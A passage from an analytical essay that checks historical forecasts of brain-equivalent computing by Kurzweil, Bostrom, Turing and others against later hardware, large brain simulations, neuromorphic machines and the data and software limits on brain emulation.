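Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines. Blue Gene/L and Roadrunner both belonged to American nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2016 the chip company Nvidia began selling the DGX-1, a $129,000 computer for AI research that ran at 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and half that speed with 32-bit numbers. That was 11 years after Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Bostrom's allowance was about right too.

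### Redoing Kurzweil's 1992 calculation

Kurzweil's first forecast, of a personal neural computer with the brain's speed by 2012, did much worse. His figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, is about 150 million times the speed of the Ricoh RN100, a gap of about 27 doublings. His date depends on two doublings every 18 months. With one doubling every 18 months, the gap would take 41 years to close, moving the date to 2033.

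This fourfold step requires both the number of parts and the speed of each part to double. Kurzweil supported it with one example, a new Ricoh neural computer that was 12 times as fast as the version from two years before. His rule predicts only a sixfold gain in two years. But two early products from one company are weak evidence for a trend that has to last two decades.

Transistor speed did not keep up with density. When engineers shrink transistors so that twice as many fit in the same area, each one switches only about 1.4 times as fast. Chip designers found other ways to raise clock speeds during the 1990s, but around 2005 heat stopped them at 3 to 4 billion cycles per second. Graphics chips still run at 2 to 3 billion. Since about 2005, nearly all the growth in computing power has come from adding more parts.

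Kurzweil's later data also contradict the fourfold step. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. Doubling every 18 months over those 47 years gives a factor of 2.7 billion, while quadrupling every 18 months would have given about 7 × 10¹⁸.

Plain doubling from the RN100 would have led to a machine handling 1.3 × 10¹² connections per second by 2012. Nvidia's GTX 680, a $499 graphics card released that year, performed 3.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Each connection takes one multiplication and one addition, so the card could handle about 1.5 × 10¹² connections per second, which is very close to the plain-doubling figure but only 1/13,000 of Kurzweil's target. Titan, a government supercomputer that Reilly lists at 1.76 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, did come near his target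 in 2012.

The fourfold step was not justified, and without it Kurzweil's own method gives 2033.

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil no longer needed the fourfold step for his later forecast. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) reprints his statement to Forbes that, on the semiconductor industry's projections, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. He expected general-purpose processors alone to take until 2025, but chose the earlier date partly because specialized chips, such as video game graphics chips, can do repetitive calculations much more cheaply.

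Graphics cards are a fair test of the forecast. AI researchers use them because they perform thousands of simple calculations at once. The table scales Nvidia's specifications for two cards to $1,000 at the launch price. The RTX 3080 came out in September 2020 at $699. The RTX 5080, which came out in January 2025 at $999, serves as the comparison for 2026.

| Number format | RTX 3080, per $1,000 | Short of 10¹⁶ by | RTX 5080, per $1,000 | Short of 10¹⁶ by |
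|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 235 times | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 178 times |
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59 times | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 44 times |
| 4-bit | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ | 15 times | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 11 times |

Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high as the 16-bit and 4-bit ones, but these higher figures apply only when half the parameters in a network are zero, and they still miss the target. The comparison also understates the cost of the hardware, since buyers often paid more than the launch price and a graphics card needs the rest of a computer to run.

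The forecasts did not specify a number format, and the choice changes the result by a factor of 16. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, which is likely more precision than necessary, since a synapse probably stores only about five bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. That might be enough to store a connection's strength, but adding up thousands of signals takes more precision. The 16-bit format is a reasonable compromise, and by that measure $1,000 of hardware fell short by a factor of 59 in 2020 and falls short by a factor of 44 today.

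Supercomputers also run faster when they use shorter numbers. El Capitan, the American machine that led the list before LineShine, performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the 64-bit test. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* gives its speed as 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on a test that uses shorter numbers for much of the arithmetic.

In each format, the newer card offers about a third more computing per dollar than the older one, or roughly 60% more after inflation. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of about 16 months for computing per dollar, which would have meant a ninefold gain between the two launches. Consumer cards may understate the trend, because his chart tracks the best value available in any kind of machine.

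His best value has problems too. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the book, points out that the last two machines on the chart are Google's Tensor Processing Units, chips designed for AI. Customers can only rent them, so somebody had to estimate an equivalent purchase price. The same reviewer fitted a line to most of the chart and found a doubling time of 18.4 months over 80 years, with a flat stretch from 1978 to 1988.

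Even Kurzweil's own figures fall short of his 2005 forecast. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he puts current computing at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. At that price, $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴, one-twentieth of the 10¹⁶ he had forecast. If performance per dollar doubled every 16 months, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ in about 2030, after the date he forecast for the software. According to AI Impacts, he also predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ by the early 2030s. At the same rate, that would happen in about 2034.

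The forecast failed because it required computing to get cheaper faster than it ever had over a long period. Kurzweil put the personal computers of 2005 at a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. For them to reach 10¹⁶ by 2025, computing per dollar had to double every ten to twelve months. By his later count, it grew 11,200-fold after 2005, doubling every 16 months. Over 20 years, the slower rate leaves computing per dollar several hundred times lower than the forecast required.

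### The lower figure of 2024

Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of how much computing the brain does. He was still using 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge. He put the figure at 10¹⁶ in 2005 and, according to the review, at 10¹⁴ in *The Singularity is Nearer*.

This lowers the required computing power by a factor of 100 from the 2005 forecast. By the new standard, $1,000 worth of graphics card matched the brain in 2020 for 16-bit calculations, though not for 32-bit ones. The forecast of "around 2020" then looks accurate.

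The new figure is defensible and matches Moravec's. But it doesn't make the old forecast correct, because a lower brain figure would also have produced an earlier date. At the rate of progress Kurzweil expected in 2005, a target of 10¹⁴ would have led him to forecast 2014 or 2015, and the hardware would still have arrived several years late.

The reviewer adds that if 10¹⁴ proves too low, Kurzweil's answer is that enough computing to simulate the proteins in every neuron will arrive soon afterwards. By the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, that level of detail takes about 10²⁷ FLOP/s, which is 43 doublings from 10¹⁴, or 57 years at Kurzweil's own rate.

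### Memory, bandwidth and links between chips

A machine can be fast enough to run a brain-sized network but have too little memory to hold it. Bostrom concentrated on speed because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. That ratio no longer holds. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, or one byte for every 3,500 operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

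Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 6,250 of these cards, at a cost of about $6.2 million. Together they would run at 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 350 times Carlsmith's central figure, so anyone building a brain-scale machine this way would be buying far more speed than it needed in order to get enough memory.

Ordinary memory chips are cheaper, but their price has also fallen more slowly than forecast. Furber expected it to fall a thousandfold in the 20 years after 2004, from $100 a gigabyte to 10 cents. By the early 2020s it had fallen to about $2. At that price, 10¹⁴ bytes cost $200,000, so Kurzweil's 1992 forecast of a personal computer with the brain's memory by 2019 also failed. The largest machines have had enough memory since at least 2011, when Japan's K computer had more than 10¹⁵ bytes, which meets even Furber's higher requirement.

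The processor also has to fetch each stored value before using it, and the rate at which it can do so is called memory bandwidth. The RTX 5080 can read just under 10¹² bytes per second and can perform about 59 calculations on 32-bit numbers for every byte it reads. If a brain model used each one-byte connection strength it fetched for only one multiplication and one addition, the card would spend most of its time waiting for data and run at about 3% of its rated speed. Companies that run language models reduce this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that each parameter they fetch is used in many calculations, but that doesn't help someone running a single brain model in real time.

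Supercomputers lose even more speed on work that involves little arithmetic for each number they fetch. A second benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), tests this with equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on HPCG, about one-hundredth of its speed on HPL. LineShine took over first place on HPCG in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10¹⁶.

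On HPCG, no listed supercomputer reached Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ until 2026, and none has reached Bostrom's 10¹⁷. HPCG is probably too pessimistic, since it uses eight-byte numbers and a brain model might need only one-byte numbers. But HPL is too optimistic, because LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical maximum on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and a brain model would be unlikely to come close.

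A network spread over thousands of chips also has to send signals between them. Furber thought the traffic to and from each of his 100,000 computers was manageable, but warned that designers would have to keep most of it between near neighbours to avoid bottlenecks.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on communication alone. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links a computer can follow each second in a large network stored in its memory. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's performance is between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Supercomputers at the time of the paper were within a factor of ten of this, and matching the brain's performance would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. In November 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku reached 10¹⁴ TEPS, within the brain's estimated range. The largest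 machines have therefore caught up with the brain in communication as well, but more than a decade after Blue Gene/L reached Moravec's figure for speed.

### Power

The brain runs on about 20 watts. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 800 times as many operations per joule as El Capitan does in 64-bit arithmetic. That ratio is about 80 with Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ and about 80,000 with Bostrom's 10¹⁷.

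The largest AI data centres now draw hundreds of megawatts. One that draws 500 megawatts uses as much power as 25 million brains. It trains new models and answers requests from very many people at once, so 500 megawatts is not the power needed to do the work of one brain.

At El Capitan's efficiency, a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would draw about 17 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than $2 an hour, so power is no obstacle to running one such machine. A million of them would need 17 gigawatts, the output of about 17 large nuclear reactors.

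## What could machines with brain-sized networks do?

Engineers have built networks with as many neurons as the human brain, and in 2012 IBM built one with about six times as many. These networks fire in patterns that partly resemble brain activity, but no team has reported one that could recognize an object or learn a skill.

Most of the projects simulate spiking neurons on a supercomputer in steps of a millisecond or less. The usual model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, adds incoming signals to a voltage that otherwise leaks away, and resets the voltage after each spike.

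### Simulations on supercomputers

IBM's best-known attempt was a network of 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, somewhat larger than a cat's cortex, which Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues described in *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (November 2009). They based the pattern of connections on measurements of the cat's visual cortex. The network filled the 144 terabytes of memory in Dawn, a Blue Gene supercomputer. It ran about 643 times slower than real time when its neurons fired once per second on average, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. According to The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009), IBM estimated that a network the size of the human cortex would need about 4 petabytes (4 × 10¹⁵ bytes) of memory and more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run in real time.

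Three years later, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012), in *10^14*, reported a run of IBM's Compass simulator on the Sequoia supercomputer with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. Compass simulates TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM was designing, and its neurons are simpler than biological ones. DARPA, the American defence research agency that sponsored the work, had set a target of 10¹⁴ synapses because estimates for the human brain are around that number. IBM reached the target with far more neurons than a human brain has, but only about 260 synapses on each. The wiring followed a map of long-distance pathways in the macaque brain. To measure how well the program used the machine, the team simulated half a second of activity, which took about 13 minutes. They said they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

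The Japanese K computer simulated fewer neurons with more connections each. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, or about 6,000 per neuron. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (2014) that 80% of the neurons excited their targets, 20% inhibited them, and the program connected them at random. The simulation was meant to test the software and the machine.

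Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer project, predicted in 2013 that computers running at 10¹⁸ operations per second could simulate the whole brain neuron by neuron, and hoped to have them within a decade. The first machine that fast appeared on the TOP500 list in 2022. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses run on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired.

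The team at Fudan University in Shanghai based this network on brain scans of its leader, Jianfeng Feng. They divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks, assigned neurons to each in proportion to its volume of grey matter, and used a scan of the nerve-fibre tracts to set the probability of a connection between any two blocks. Their synapse count may be too high, because the averages they give, 1,000 inputs per neuron in most of the brain and 100 in the cerebellum, add up to only 23.9 trillion, exactly half the stated total. Counting two types of receptor at each connection as separate synapses would explain the difference.

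Lu and colleagues also tried to show that their model behaved like a brain. At rest, its simulated scanner signal had a correlation of 0.93 with Feng's real one. But the program had been adjusting connection strengths to follow that same signal, so the correlation shows that the model can be fitted to a brain but is little evidence that it can predict one. The team also did the fitting on a smaller version with 200 million neurons, then drew random connection strengths from it for the full network.

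In the second test, a volunteer from the team looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. Lu and colleagues worked out the input to the model's visual region from the volunteer's brain scan rather than from the pictures, injected that input and let the activity spread. Across the whole brain, the simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real ones. A formula trained on the volunteer's real brain activity then converted the model's activity into ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings. The model therefore passed signals between regions in a partly realistic way, but it relied on the volunteer's brain to process the pictures.

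Among simulations of human-sized networks, the one with the most connections so far dates from September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, using brain scans to set the broad pattern of wiring. They ran the model in a normal and an epileptic condition, and describe the firing in the epileptic one as more irregular and clustered. Their evidence is a pair of plots showing 5,638 of the neurons, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans.

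| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on Dawn, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 643 seconds per spike per second of average firing | Measurements of cat visual cortex |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 seconds | Map of macaque pathways |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 seconds | Random |
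| Fudan University, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds | One person's brain scans, random in detail |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Brain scans, random in detail |

Shannon's ten billion circuit elements were therefore within reach by 2012, and so was a network with as many neurons as the human brain. Matching the brain's number of synapses is harder. RIKEN described the K computer's network as 1% of the brain's, which implies that the whole brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. By that count, CerebroSim has reached 10% of the brain's total.

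CerebroSim also shows how little of a supercomputer's rated speed a brain simulation can use. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical maximum of the processors it ran on. This is close to LineShine's result on the HPCG benchmark. Messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, but the links work efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes. The simulation needed less memory than IBM had predicted, however. The whole brain fits on 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

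### Markram's objection and his own forecast

IBM's 2009 announcement provoked a public dispute about what a brain simulation is. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), the announcement from IBM's partner laboratory at Berkeley, presented the work as significant progress towards a computer with the brain's perceptual and cognitive abilities. Within days Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led Blue Brain, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called it a scam.

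Markram complained that IBM had used "point neurons", with no branches, no detailed ion channels and "the simplest possible equation", according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, had already said that the simulation did not function as powerfully as a cat's brain. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain, insisting that it was only a cat-scale simulation. The prize was for computing performance, which Markram's objection did not affect, but he was right that the result showed almost nothing about how a cat thinks.

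Markram's criticism also raised questions about his own project, Blue Brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung discussed them in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. Blue Brain divided each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments, which made its neurons much more realistic than IBM's. But nobody had mapped the connections in the cortex, so Markram had to assume that a synapse formed with some fixed probability wherever the branches of two neurons touched. Researchers had already found exceptions to this rule. Seung also complained that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success, so nobody could tell whether it was making progress.

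*When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) quotes Markram as forecasting in 2009 that "we can do it in 10 years", referring to a human brain. According to IEEE Spectrum, he wanted a conscious machine that would one day talk back to him.

Nothing like this existed in 2019. Blue Brain's main publication, in 2015, described a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The human brain has about 2.8 million times as many. By then the European Union had made Markram a leader of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme that began in October 2013. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's aims and management. In 2015 the project replaced its leadership and turned towards building databases and computing tools for other researchers. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain ended in 2024, without either producing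 a working simulation of a human brain.

Detailed simulation is still slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a detailed model that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity in the rat's primary somatosensory cortex, the region Blue Brain reconstructed. That is more than 800 times slower than real time, for a small part of a rat's brain. According to Feng and colleagues, the largest run with neurons of this kind covered the whole mouse cortex. A Japanese and American team ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025, simulating nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

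More computing power would therefore have let Markram's team run a larger network, but they would still have had to guess the connections.

### Neuromorphic machines

Designers of neuromorphic hardware try to avoid the slowness of these simulations. They place memory next to the circuits that act as neurons, so that data travel a short distance, and most of the circuits work only when a spike arrives. Furber went on to build one of the largest of these machines, SpiNNaker, in Manchester, which reached its full size of one million simple processors in 2018. He aimed to simulate up to a billion neurons, about 1% of the number in the human brain, in real time.

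These machines have solved the speed problem for small networks. Senk (2026) reviews attempts to run a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and the full set of about 300 million synapses that a real patch would have. Within a few years, competing teams ran it in real time and then faster, while using much less energy.

The largest machines are impressive mainly for their number of neurons. Intel announced Hala Point in April 2024, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and said it could run a network of that size 20 times faster than real time. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey followed in 2025, with more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses. Intel's machine has about 110 synapses per neuron and Zhejiang's about 50, compared with 1,000 or more in the brain. Each machine has about a thousandth as many synapses as the lowest common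 estimate for the brain.

In December 2023, Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth, a machine designed to match the brain's speed. It is meant to process 228 trillion synaptic signals per second, which is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for the human brain. The hardware claim is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which network the machine should run.

Zhejiang University reported that its Darwin Monkey computer could solve mathematical problems using a language model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. That ability came from the model and its training. The university also used the computer to simulate animal brains at various scales, but those simulated networks did not do mathematics.

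### Why size did not bring intelligence

The main problem is that these networks contain very little information about how a brain is organized. In CerebroSim, an unusually clear example, the wiring comes from a table of how strongly each of about 20,000 blocks of brain tissue connects to each of the others. The table has at most 400 million entries, or one for every 250,000 synapses. The program draws the individual connections and their strengths at random within the limits set by the table.

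Feng and colleagues' program can save memory by discarding a neuron's connections and regenerating them from a random seed whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. This regeneration works only because the connections never change and are fully determined by the table and the seed. If a network had learned something, its connection strengths would depend on its experience, and the program would have to store them.

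Genes and learning both shape a real brain's wiring, but the scans don't record the effects of either at the level of single neurons. They show which regions have thick bundles of fibres between them but, as Lu and colleagues point out, not which way the signals travel. A brain wired from such a scan might have the right amount of traffic between regions but would have the wrong connections between neurons, just as a telephone network rebuilt from the number of calls between each pair of towns would connect the wrong people.

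Some of the networks could change their own connections. In the K computer run, synapses between excitatory neurons became stronger or weaker depending on the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons they connected, as neuroscientists have observed in real tissue. IBM's 2009 network also had synapses of this kind. But neither project gave its network prolonged experience to learn from or a task to improve at. The two human-sized networks had no learning at all. Feng and colleagues left it out because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

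Even with the right learning rule, these simulations would be far too slow. The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of its network's activity, so a 20-year education would take 48,000 years. At the best speed Lu and colleagues achieved, it would take 1,300 years. Hala Point's claimed speed would reduce this to one year, but for a network with about a thousandth of the brain's synapses.

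The experiments clearly showed that having as many neurons and synapses as a brain is not enough by itself to make a network intelligent. They leave open whether a brain-sized network could be intelligent, because nobody has yet run one with realistic connections or trained one for long on a task.

### What limits brain emulation now

An emulation needs a wiring map, called a connectome, and enough recordings of activity to work out what each neuron and synapse does. To make the map, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. To record activity, researchers put electrodes into a living brain or make its neurons glow when active.

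Electrode recording and calcium imaging have both improved a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recordings now capture about 100 times as much data as in 2008, counting the number of neurons and how often each is sampled. Electrodes can follow several thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging is slower but covers about a million neurons in the mouse cortex and nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

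The roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 mapped neurons, shows why a wiring map is not enough. Seung explained that the map did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Most of the worm's neurons also do not produce spikes, so the usual simple models do not apply, and recording from them is difficult. The 302 neurons belong to about 100 types, so a modeller has to work out almost every pair of neurons separately. Modellers have since made partial progress. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes BAAIWorm, which links a detailed model of the circuit between the worm's senses and muscles to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Zanichelli and colleagues say models of this type now reproduce specific behaviours.

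The fruit fly is the most encouraging case. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum cited a fly reacting to sugar water as something nobody could simulate. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues have since modeled the fly's whole brain using FlyWire, a complete wiring map with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used simple integrate-and-fire neurons and inferred from each neuron's chemical signals whether it excites or inhibits its targets. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding.

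CerebroSim has about 860,000 times as many neurons as the fly model and uses much the same kind of neuron. But the fly model produces more results that biologists can check, because its wiring comes from a real fly brain. Those results are some evidence against Markram's view that realistic neurons matter most, although predicting a feeding circuit is far from reproducing a fly's whole behaviour. The model is not close to a complete emulation, because it lacks learning and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond.

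Researchers have simulated the mouse's whole cortex but have no wiring map of its whole brain. Imaging even a small mammal's brain at the resolution needed for such a map could take up to an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) of storage, and people would have to correct far more tracing errors, because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes. Recordings are also incomplete, since imaging can follow a million neurons in a mouse, a small fraction of its brain, and blurs individual spikes together.

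Researchers also rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain, which makes it hard to learn how one determines the other. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recording activity alone is often not enough, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. They want more experiments in which researchers switch chosen neurons on or off and observe the effect. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so some of the delay may come from a lack of effort.

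### Is missing data a software problem?

A brain's wiring and synaptic strengths count as software. The failure of the large simulations would therefore clearly support the two-stage forecast, because the hardware came first and the software to make it intelligent was missing.

But a programmer with an unlimited computer still could not work out the wiring of a mouse's brain without data. Someone has to slice the brain and photograph it, which takes microscopes, laboratory staff and money. Missing data is therefore a third bottleneck, alongside hardware and software, with its own rate of progress. Kurzweil expected scanning to improve along with computing. He was partly right, since better AI has made tracing neurons much cheaper, but it has helped less with recording living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of large brains to remain incomplete for the foreseeable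 future.

A software problem would also remain after the data arrived. Lu and colleagues note that even a complete record of every neuron's activity would leave trillions of parameters to fit, and that nobody has the mathematical tools to do it. Researchers also can't yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections. For brain emulation, then, hardware is largely available, data is scarce, and the methods for turning data into a working model are still undeveloped. AI in general can avoid the data bottleneck, because engineers can train a network's connections on examples instead of measuring them in a brain.

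A forecast of emulation therefore needs a separate date for the data, which can't be derived from Moore's law. By a rough comparison, the cost of mapping has fallen much more slowly than the price of computing. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map, published in 1986, and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. That is one halving every five years or so, compared with every 16 to 18 months for computing. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Reducing this to $1 billion would take 13 halvings, or almost 70 years at the same pace. The wait could be much shorter if the recent gains from AI tracing continue, but $100 is probably too low a starting price for human neurons, which are much larger than those of a fish larva.

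## Why was the software expected to take longer?

Most forecasters expected the software to take longer because they assumed that people would have to understand how minds or brains work before they could program one. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made an early estimate of the labour involved. He also proposed avoiding that labour by programming a machine that could learn and then teaching it. Engineers now build their most capable AI systems in roughly this way, and did not have to understand the brain first.

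### Turing's sixty programmers

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

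Turing expected little trouble from the hardware. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the lower end. He guessed that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions, and that 10⁹ bits would be enough to play the imitation game. That was half his estimate of the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and engineers in 1950 could already build a store of 10⁷ bits. Speed did not worry him either, because the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

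"The problem is mainly one of programming", he wrote. He measured the job by his own output of about 1,000 digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people could finish it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. The sum works out as follows:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This matches his figure for the storage, so he was picturing people filling the entire store by hand, with no days off.

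The hardware half of Turing's prediction came true almost exactly. Personal computers sold in 2000 commonly had 64 or 128 megabytes of memory, which is 0.5 to 1 billion bits. But no program of that year came close to playing the imitation game as well as he had predicted. His calculation covers only the time needed to write the program, not the time needed to work out what to write, which is where later pessimists put most of the delay.

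### A child's mind and an education

Turing wanted a faster method than having sixty programmers write the whole program. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could instead write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. He assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

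Turing did not expect to find a good child program on the first try. Experimenters would have to test one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution but expected the search to go faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change to correct it. He had already taught one such machine a few things, though by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

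Turing also saw that pupils learn slowly from rewards and punishments. Each one conveys very little, so how much a pupil can learn from them is limited by how many the teacher gives. He wanted the teacher to also give orders in a symbolic language. Developers of language models have addressed the same problem differently, by training a model to predict the next word in a text and using the actual next word to correct each guess. A book of 100,000 words therefore provides about 100,000 corrections without a teacher.

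In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing warned that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. He still counted it as a machine, since earlier in the paper he had wanted his definition to include a machine whose builders had got it to work by experiment and could not explain how it worked.

He was wrong about the amount of teaching, at least for the methods engineers use today. Developers train the largest language models on thousands of times more words than a person hears in a lifetime. The notebook also turned out to be far bigger than 10⁹ bits. Teaching a machine saves people from writing its knowledge by hand, but it takes a large amount of computing instead.

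### Software that does not improve as chips do

Fifty years after Turing's paper, most programmers still wrote software by hand, and Jaron Lanier thought they did it badly. Lanier, a computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", was one of the critics Sandberg had named. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (September 2000), he complained that people could not write software much better as computers got much faster. He had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s, and was dismayed that the industry now placed its hopes in Linux, which he considered the same thing under a new name. He also saw a "reverse Moore's Law", by which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the gains from new hardware. He admitted that his criticism was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

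Part of Lanier's explanation was mathematical. Doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time needed to solve it, so faster chips help less than they seem to. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Around 1990, Lanier's laptop took an hour to index its files. Ten years later, a far faster laptop took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs also accumulate old code that later programmers have to work around.

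Lanier's most general complaint was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so it has to be perfect in a world where most things are approximate. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome all these problems without intellectual breakthroughs that nobody could foresee.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more from them. He offered speech recognition as proof of progress. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and took three hours to train. By 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and took five minutes to train. The improvement is real but a poor measure of software alone, because the later program ran on a much faster computer and sold to a much larger market.

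Kurzweil's other figures support Lanier more than he admitted. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled about every year. Between 2001 and 2029, those rates would make programmers 25 times as productive and increase computing power per dollar about 270 million times. If intelligent software had to come from ordinary programming, it would take a long time by his own numbers. But he was also counting on engineers to study and imitate the brain, and on what he called self-organizing methods, including neural networks, which can develop complicated behaviour that no programmer has written.

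Lanier also described colleagues who imagined running a neural network on Linux until Moore's law made it so huge and fast that it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. He replied that in every known example, the part of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for instance, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

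Language models are a good counterexample. They are huge neural networks, usually running on Linux, and training changes only their parameters. Yet engineers can train the same architecture to translate, write programs or play chess by giving it different examples. The complaint about brittleness also applies less well to them, because a network with slightly wrong parameters usually gives slightly worse answers instead of crashing, though it can still make a serious mistake in fluent prose. Turing had expected learning machines to be fallible, since what a machine has learned is never completely certain.

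Lanier was right about how much computing larger problems need. Training a network with twice as many parameters on twice as many examples takes about four times as much computing.

### Algorithms that nobody had found

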